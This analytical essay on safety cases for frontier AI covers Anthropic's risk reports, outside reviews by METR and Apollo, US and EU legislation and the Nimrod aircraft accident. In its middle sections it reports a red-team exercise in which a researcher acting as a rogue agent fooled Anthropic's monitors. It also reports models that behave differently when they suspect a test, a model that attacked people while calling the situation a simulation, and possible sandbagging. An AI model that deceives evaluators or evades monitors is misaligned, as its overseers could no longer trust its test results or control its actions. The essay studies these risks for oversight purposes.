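For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic combines a safeguard argument with an inability argument. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known weapons, which calls for safeguards, but unable to replace the scarce experts needed to create new ones. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about new weapons for Mythos 5.2.

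Some of its evidence came from an exercise in which teams used the model on two research problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants on each problem, 13 on one and 14 on the other said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work.

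The inability argument thus relies on poor judgement cancelling out a large gain in speed. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the higher threshold, but asked what number would have led Anthropic to decide otherwise. At some point a model will improve sharply, or someone will find a way around its weaknesses, and Mowshowitz was not convinced that this method would detect the change in advance.

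The doubt is reasonable because a developer can learn little from a series of modest gains about when the remaining obstacle will disappear. Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A reviewer can therefore ask whether the judgement seems sensible, but cannot check the result against a limit set before the test.

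Mowshowitz disagreed more strongly about automated research. METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold instead concerns how fast AI's overall capabilities improve. They must improve twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed significantly, and automation must plausibly account for much of the difference.

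In July 2026, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold would not apply if AI only offset a slowdown from other causes. A laboratory could then get half its progress from AI and remain below the threshold. Anthropic's choice makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself and accelerates. But the wording matters because crossing the threshold can make outside review and some delays compulsory, and Anthropic both writes the definition and decides whether its models meet it.

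### Who checks the companies' arguments

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, with varying access. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR received an unredacted version and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the text, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

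METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went deeper, because Anthropic also shared extensive private data. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low. But they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and so disputed a step that determines which precautions apply.

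These reviews came too late to affect the releases they might have informed. The August report describes the position on 15 July, and METR published its reviews on 20 October and 5 November. In between, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, already found the gap between the July cut-off and August publication long, given how quickly AI was changing. Outsiders did examine Mythos 5.2 itself, and its system card includes work by METR and AISI, but testing a model is a smaller task than reviewing the whole argument for releasing it.

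The August report also contained a correction. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the classifiers that screen for biological weapons had not covered these chats for 11 months, which led Anthropic to downgrade its February verdict. This shows that a reviewer needs to check facts as well as reasoning, because a well-reasoned safeguard argument can still fail if the safeguard is not switched on. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to disclose such departures from earlier ones, but the company can disclose only those it finds.

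Reviewers who work inside a company can look for these faults directly. A METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and plans. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

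Apollo Research has proposed a similar role with a structure closer to a safety case. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes how outside evaluators would test six specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of a model, that they would detect an agent escaping the company's control, and that people can trust the monitors themselves. Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. METR has also tested an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, before its release.

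### When the model suspects a test

Apollo had already discounted its own alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness, and the problem has grown since. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's own measure is narrower. Investigators examined the model's internal computations during simulated conversations, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached the score indicating such influence in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The two measures are compatible, because a model may suspect a test without acting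 differently.

To see how much the difference matters, suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 5% chance of being secretly misaligned. A misaligned model that does not notice the test fails it 90% of the time, while an aligned model always passes. The table shows the chance that the model is misaligned after it passes, assuming a misaligned model behaves well whenever its awareness affects the result.

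| Share of tests in which awareness hides misalignment | Remaining chance of misalignment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 43% | 2.5% |
| 96% | 4.8% |

Passing the test cuts the risk by about nine-tenths in the first row but provides almost no information in the last. Where Mythos 5.2 falls in this range is unknown, because neither published percentage measures how often awareness hides bad behaviour. cheema mainly objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

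A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well to pass, or it may decide that nothing is real and that harmful actions do not matter. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the AISI incident in simulations and found the second pattern. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

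Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it believes nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight. The 39% result for Mythos 5 is a warning whether or not the model recognised the simulation, but the 3.1% result for Mythos 5.2 could reflect better training, greater awareness or both. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagreed over this question when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models.

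Evaluation awareness most weakens the August report's claim that hidden, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, because one of the claim's four supports is the alignment assessment. It also weakens the claim about misalignment that appears only in some contexts, since "not being tested" could be one of those contexts. It has less effect on the claim that models lack strong covert capabilities, though sandbagging remains possible. It also has less effect on the evidence from how Anthropic trained its models, provided that evidence does not also come from the models' behaviour in tests.

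Evaluation awareness undermines safeguards less than other parts of the safety case, because people can test safeguards without relying on the model's good behaviour. METR's researcher knew that the exercise was a test and tried to defeat the monitors anyway. But that result depends on reading an agent's plans, and AISI found that several properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than they expected. A developer that responds to evaluation awareness by relying more on monitors therefore has to keep showing that the monitors work.

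In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and that Anthropic said this made its behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Mowshowitz still tentatively agreed that the risk of misalignment was low. That conclusion can still hold if the safeguards and the evidence from training are strong enough, but the 3.1% figure supports it less than it first appears to.

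The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al., 2026) calls for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested, and for secure access for independent third parties. Companies have moved faster on access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reports that the company has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to that of employees, and proposes a law requiring frontier developers to have such evaluators. This access would let evaluators study how people actually use a model, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

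Amodei's essay also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 30 November 2026). Earlier in November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide when to resume releases, but they would need the approval of the board and the Trust if their case relied heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

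## Safety cases in law and in proposals for law

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a regulator to accept a safety case before a developer releases a general-purpose AI model. The EU comes closest. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process in which developers justify to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. California and New York require developers to publish documents but not to provide such a justification. The main bill before the US Congress in late 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and Anthropic was circulating a draft of its own. Neither would make developers prove that a model is safe before release. The government would have to justify any suspension, although the FRONTIER Act would let it suspend a model first and defend its evidence afterwards.

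| | What the developer must do | When | What it takes to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Justify to the AI Office why the risk is acceptable | By release | The European Commission needs grounds to intervene under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | By release | The law gives no official this power |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, from January 2027 | By release | The law gives no official this power |
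| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Publish similar documents; the largest developers also hire a licensed verifier | Report by release; verifier's assessment at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce must find, at least provisionally, an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft (bill) | Publish safety plans and pay for outside evaluation | Evaluation every 180 days | The Commerce Department must convince a federal court of such a risk |

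The clearest links between these instruments and the two international documents are the people involved. Bengio, the Report's chair, was one of the chairs who drafted the EU Code's chapter on safety and security. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, SB 53 carries out the recommendations of a Californian expert group. Bommasani, one of the Report's writers, was also a lead writer for that group. The FRONTIER Act cites neither the Report nor the Singapore Consensus, and does not use the term "safety case". In Anthropic's draft, the findings section, where legislators usually give their reasons, is empty.

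### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to do serious, large-scale harm. The Code is a voluntary way to meet those duties, as its chairs explain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. A developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

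A signatory divides each risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do, decides in advance which tiers are acceptable, and then assesses the model before release. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains that the developer must also quantify a safety margin, which allows for gaps in the tests and for people who get around the safeguards. In an invented example, the unacceptable tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, and the new model completes 45%. If better prompting could add 20 percentage points, the 15-point margin is too small, and the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model.

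Developers must repeat the process before a significant update. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

The developer records the outcome in a Model Report, which justifies in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, states the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and explains how the developer decided to go ahead. The report is in substance a safety case, because it connects evidence to a conclusion about acceptable risk and identifies the assumptions that could fail.

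The report is still weaker than the safety case that Buhl and colleagues proposed. The developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not have to divide its justification into claims that a reviewer can challenge one by one. The AI Office receives the report but does not have to accept it before the model goes on the market.

The AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

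These powers enforce the Act, not the Code, so a badly argued Model Report is not in itself an offence, though it would be poor evidence that the developer had met its legal duties. The burden of proof therefore shifts at release from the developer, which has to justify going ahead, to the Commission, which has to give grounds for intervening.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their catastrophic risk assessments, and report serious incidents (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow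 the published framework.

A developer can do all this without arguing that a model is acceptably safe. A company could set its threshold for dangerous capability so high that no model would reach it, publish the threshold, run the promised tests, report the results honestly and comply with the law, even if its model were dangerous. Buhl and colleagues made the same point about companies' voluntary frameworks.

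In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The California Assembly's analysis describes the bill's successor, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited release where the risk of critical harm was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state will set up an office to oversee developers, but they will not need its approval to release a model. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that Illinois has added a requirement for independent audits in its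 own SB 315.

Both laws therefore require material that a developer could use in a safety case, without requiring the safety case itself. Their documentation requirements overlap so much that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on both the EU chapter and SB 53. A developer that has written a Model Report for the EU already has most of what California requires, but one that has only met California's requirements would still have to write the Model Report's justification.

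### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam was seeking in August to add language on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

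The bill's basic duties resemble California's, but very large developers would have more duties. A developer is very large if, over three years, it has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI. It would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The verification would cover models used only internally as well as those released.

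Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act defines "acceptable". A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A hypothetical model that would bring $5 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would fail this test, because its expected damage is $10 billion.

A model that failed could stay on the market. The verifier would recommend corrections, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. The Commerce Department could make some corrections compulsory by regulation, but the bill itself lets the government suspend a model only if the Secretary of Commerce finds, at least provisionally, an "imminent catastrophic risk".

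The bill defines this as a "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Because the definition gives no minimum probability, one Secretary might act on the 1% chance in the example and another might not. A model could therefore fail the verifier's test and still remain in use.

The FRONTIER Act would provide several things that safety cases need and state laws lack, including a standard for acceptable risk and a qualified reviewer. If the verifier decided that new information had invalidated an earlier finding, it would have to report this within seven days. But developers would not have to write the safety argument themselves, and nobody would have to approve it before release.

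### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft on 16 October 2026. Rijo (2026) notes in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* that it is 37 pages long and does not name the company. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, then confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model already in use gives substantial help with a biological weapon and judges the danger imminent. Both proposals would require the evaluator to alert Commerce within 72 hours, but their procedures differ after that.

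| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| First step | The Secretary can suspend the model on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger is too close | Commerce asks a federal court to suspend it |
| Burden of proof | At a hearing that the developer can request, the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" | Commerce must make a detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings |
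| Who decides | The Secretary, with later review by a court | The court, without deference to Commerce or the evaluator |
| Length of suspension | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | Initially 45 days |
| Evaluators | Need a licence, which Commerce can revoke | Certify themselves |

The government carries the burden of proof under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft. The FRONTIER Act would let it suspend a model while the parties argue, but under Anthropic's draft the model would stay in use until a court ruled.

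Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, a court ruling on a model's suspension would have to consider how it might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

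The draft is stricter in some respects. It would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better. But Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

Cimino defended the court procedure. He called the power to halt a model substantial and wanted courts to "apply a meaningful standard", but accepted that the standard must not be so high that nobody can use the power. He compared it to emergency action on workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that US workplace safety law already lets the government obtain a temporary court order without notifying the employer.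 He added that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should be able to suspend a model first and argue afterwards.

The draft bill would not make a "strong argument" for safety a condition of release, although Anthropic's own policy recommends such an argument to the whole industry. Cimino said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted in law.

Both proposals would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to rewrite this part, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

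### What triggers the duties

A law could instead set a series of capability limits and require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass each one. This would place the burden of proof on developers in advance, but only if the law measured capability well, because the developer of a dangerous model that never reached a limit would not have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

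Suppose the limit were on how well a model predicts text. A company could build a far more capable agent without exceeding the limit by using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. This training could make the model much better at writing software without making it better at predicting text.

SB 53 and both federal proposals set their thresholds by computing power. The FRONTIER Act counts reinforcement learning and other later training, which closes the gap that counting only the original training run would leave. But Commerce could raise the bill's threshold and not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would not be subject to the bill's duties until Congress lowered the threshold.

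### Who should carry the burden of proof

The main argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that they have the information. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove that a system is dangerous even though only the company can examine it freely. Mowshowitz points out that the government would probably depend on the evaluator to learn what happens inside the company, and that the company would choose the evaluator.

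The burden of proof also affects a company's incentive to test. A company that benefits from inconclusive results has little commercial reason to pay for better tests. If it must show that its system is safe, each unanswered question delays sales, so it has a reason to fund research that would provide answers, including much of what the Singapore Consensus recommends.

Cost is an objection, though a limited one for the largest companies. If assessments cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, that would be 1.5% of the AI spending threshold for a "very large" company under the FRONTIER Act. Smaller developers would find the same bill much harder to pay. Delay could cost more than the assessment, and would also hurt people who would have benefited from a model that turned out to be safe.

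A more serious problem is that regulators may be unable to judge the arguments. An agency without enough specialists would have to either approve safety cases it could not check or delay safe models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act partly because private verifiers have more expertise and capacity than the government. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can also improve their methods faster than Congress can amend a law.

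That market barely exists yet. The sponsors seem to recognise this, because the bill would give developers at least a year to hire a verifier after Commerce licensed the first one with room for clients, and would have government auditors report annually on the market's capacity. Private verifiers might also go easy on the companies that pay them. To deter this, the bill would allow a verifier to lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be too dangerous, but that penalty may come only after the harm has occurred.

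Officials could also abuse a power to withhold approval. An official who only has to remain unconvinced has more power over a company than one who has to prove a danger. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse a power to block models, especially by threatening to use it. But he argues that the government already blocks models ad hoc, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a formal procedure with quick access to the courts would be better.

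Legislators can split the burden of proof between developers and regulators. Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade whoever decides. The EU Code comes close to making developers produce the evidence and leaving the Commission with the duty to persuade. This deals with the problem of information and limits the scope for abuse, but a model can still go on sale when the evidence about it is unclear. To prevent that, a law would have to make developers persuade a reviewer before release, at least for the most dangerous capabilities. Published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal would make the reviewer's power harder to abuse.

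## The Nimrod aircraft and the arguments against safety cases

A law that makes developers persuade a reviewer protects the public only if the reviewer examines the argument. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case was about 18 months old at the time. An independent adviser had signed off the manufacturer's part of the work without reading any of its reports.

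Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, examined the accident for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*, published in 2009. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the deaths.

### How the Nimrod safety case missed the fire

The fuel probably overflowed from a valve while XV230 was refuelling in the air. It ran back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in through joints and reached a bay containing a very hot air duct. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the valve and the duct worked as designed, and the crew operated the aircraft correctly. The danger came from how the parts were combined. Engineers had installed the duct in about 1969, extended it for extra air conditioning in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Inspectors could have passed each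 part separately without noticing the hazard.

From September 2002, regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, completed the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

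According to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open", with no adequate solution, and 30% "unclassified", with no rating of the risk. The fire hazard from the hot duct, number H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

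The MOD team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully, but it still signed off BAE's work, as did QinetiQ. The team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". In November 2004, while the work was still under way, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been taken as a warning.

The Military Aviation Authority, the MOD's regulator for military flying, lists several statements in the safety case that were false or far too optimistic.

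| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and suppress fires protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot duct operated only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout flights |
| Insulation covered the duct | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006, operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

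Crews and mechanics at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, could have corrected these errors, but few knew the safety case existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. Those who wrote and approved it assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a record of what they already believed.

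### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change how people used them. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, he called them "invaluable" when properly used (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The review had recommended a single, concise "Risk Case" for each type of aircraft, kept up to date throughout the aircraft's life and supported by one register of risks. The new name would remind authors to manage risk, not to assume safety. People who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role in writing the Risk Case, and the MOD would no longer outsource it to industry.

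The MOD did not adopt the new name, "risk case". Feakins and colleagues report that it reviewed risk cases and rejected them, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual still requires a safety case. The manual includes much of the advice, such as maintenance throughout an aircraft's life, but it also records that years after the accident, safety cases were still too often just stores of evidence, with no argument to connect the evidence to the claim.

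The term "risk case" has since reappeared in AI. Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers examine risk cases alongside safety cases, and the International AI Safety Report cites the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. They are right about the history, but a second document might still be useful, since nobody involved with the Nimrod had the task of arguing that it was dangerous.

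### Looking for support instead of flaws

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, is the most prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) identifies confirmation bias as one of her main objections, since people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. The paper replies that a good safety case also has to examine why the system may be unsafe.

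Good intentions may not be enough to keep confirmation bias out of a safety case. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that this is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. The better remedy is to have someone else challenge the safety case. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, explains that this is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on questioning the safety cases they receive. He helped develop both regimes, so he is not neutral, but his point is sound. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on how well it is challenged, and QinetiQ hardly challenged the Nimrod's.

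Leveson also objects to safety cases that engineers write too late to change the design. The Nimrod was an extreme example, since XV230 had entered service in 1969. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the idea that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Their answer on timing is less convincing for AI, because Feakins and colleagues found that authors concentrate on the finished model.

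AI researchers also disagree about whether safety cases encourage bias. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* collects expert views on both sides. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects safety cases to have "bad epistemic effects" because they put researchers in the position of arguing that a model is safe. He would prefer that companies publish risk reports and focus on collecting evidence. Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 proposal, says that working on safety cases clarified his thinking and led him to consider a rare failure in which one copy of a model turns against people and persuades all the other copies to do the same. Tests of a single copy might never reveal this failure.

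Feakins and colleagues reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Renaming the document would not remove the motive for bias, because a company that writes a risk report still wants to release its model. Greenblatt's format does have the advantage that its author can report a serious danger without having failed at the task.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

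Nobody has good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as their supporters admit. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, describe the evidence for the method's value as poor, and published accounts of successful projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) make the same admission in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*.

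Both sides have overstated what the accident record shows. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published data for the North Sea do not support the claim. On the other side, Zotov (2021) writes in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* that the recurring major accidents in the North Sea stopped after safety cases were introduced.

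Major accidents are too rare for a simple comparison like Zotov's to prove much. A region that averages one disaster every ten years has about a 14% chance of going 20 years without one, even if nothing about its safety changes. Technology, management and regulators also change over such a period, and researchers cannot easily separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the safety case. Counting minor injuries instead doesn't help, because a platform close to an explosion can still have few falls and cuts.

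Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits of Britain's safety case rules. It found good support for the view that the rules improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Opinions about safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. These findings make it plausible that safety cases help, but they mostly record what people in the industry believed.

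Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that most other safety activities lack such evidence too. They think researchers should compare where safety cases and the alternatives work better, since money spent on a safety case can't be spent on something else. The main alternative is a detailed technical standard. Leveson compares safety cases with the American nuclear submarine programme. Wilkinson answers that one organisation runs that fleet, which has only a few classes of submarine, while many companies operate offshore platforms, which differ greatly from one another.

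AI resembles the platforms more than the submarines in this respect. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, argues that fixed standards suit conservative fields, where engineers can build on long experience, but are likely to be less effective where innovation outpaces the standards. This is a reason to prefer safety cases to a detailed rulebook for new AI models, though it is not evidence that the safety cases will be good.

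### What a number for confidence means

Most safety cases end in a yes-or-no claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe", although the claim is uncertain. In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Barrett and colleagues argue that these claims should be probabilistic, so that readers can judge how likely they are to hold. An anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases* agrees that a safety claim should come with a level of confidence, but says this level is hard to determine.

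Suppose a safety case needs all five of its premises to be true, and a reviewer is 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves about a 23% chance that at least one is false.

The calculation can help a developer decide what to work on. If confidence is 99% in four premises and 60% in the fifth, the result is 58%, and only better evidence for the weak premise will improve it much. But the result depends heavily on numbers that usually come from judgement. It is 95% if confidence in each of the five premises is 99%, and 59% if confidence in each is 90%, so a reviewer who can't tell 90% from 99% has little reason to trust a result of 77%.

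Multiplication also misleads when the premises are related.

| How the five premises are related | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| A single error would make all of them false together | 95% |
| They are independent | 77% |
| No two of them can be false at once | 75% |

In an AI safety case, several premises may rest on the same tests. If the model detects those tests and changes its behaviour, that one error could undermine all of them. Multiplying the probabilities to get 77% would then overstate the combined doubt, but the original 95% for each premise might have been far too high.

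The error is more dangerous with layered safeguards, where any one would be enough to prevent harm. If a single flaw could defeat them all, treating them as independent makes the system look far safer than it is.

The system may still be safe if a premise is false, so its probability of being safe can be higher than the 77% probability that all five premises are true. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor observes that critics of safety arguments are almost always right about the holes in them, yet many of the systems turn out to be acceptably safe. If the system is certain to be safe when all five premises are true, and has a 90% chance of being safe when at least one is false, its overall chance of being safe is about 98%.

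That may be good enough for some products, but it falls far short of the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which is a one-in-ten-million chance of catastrophe per year. If the argument has a 23% chance of failing, meeting that limit would require a failed argument to lead to catastrophe less than about once in two million years of use. That claim would need separate evidence.

A calculation of confidence in a safety case covers only the premises stated in it. The Nimrod safety case did not consider fuel running back along the fuselage, so a confidence figure for its premises would not have included that risk.

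Diagrams can create a similar false confidence. Many engineers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which connects boxes for goals, arguments and evidence. Haddon-Cave had seen drawings yards long and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". Feakins and colleagues found a simpler fault in one AI template, which links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without an argument explaining why the evidence is sufficient.

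### Honest authors and skilled reviewers

The Nimrod safety case failed because BAE Systems concealed how much work it had left undone and the reviewers did not read its reports. A careful reader could have discovered the unfinished work from those reports.

Reading the document may still not be enough. At an earlier inquiry by Lord Cullen, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Anyone who had looked in the Nimrod's bay would have found no fire suppression system. Anthropic discovered an equivalent fault when it found that its biological weapons filters had not covered contractors' chats for 11 months. A reviewer would have needed access to the company's systems to find it.

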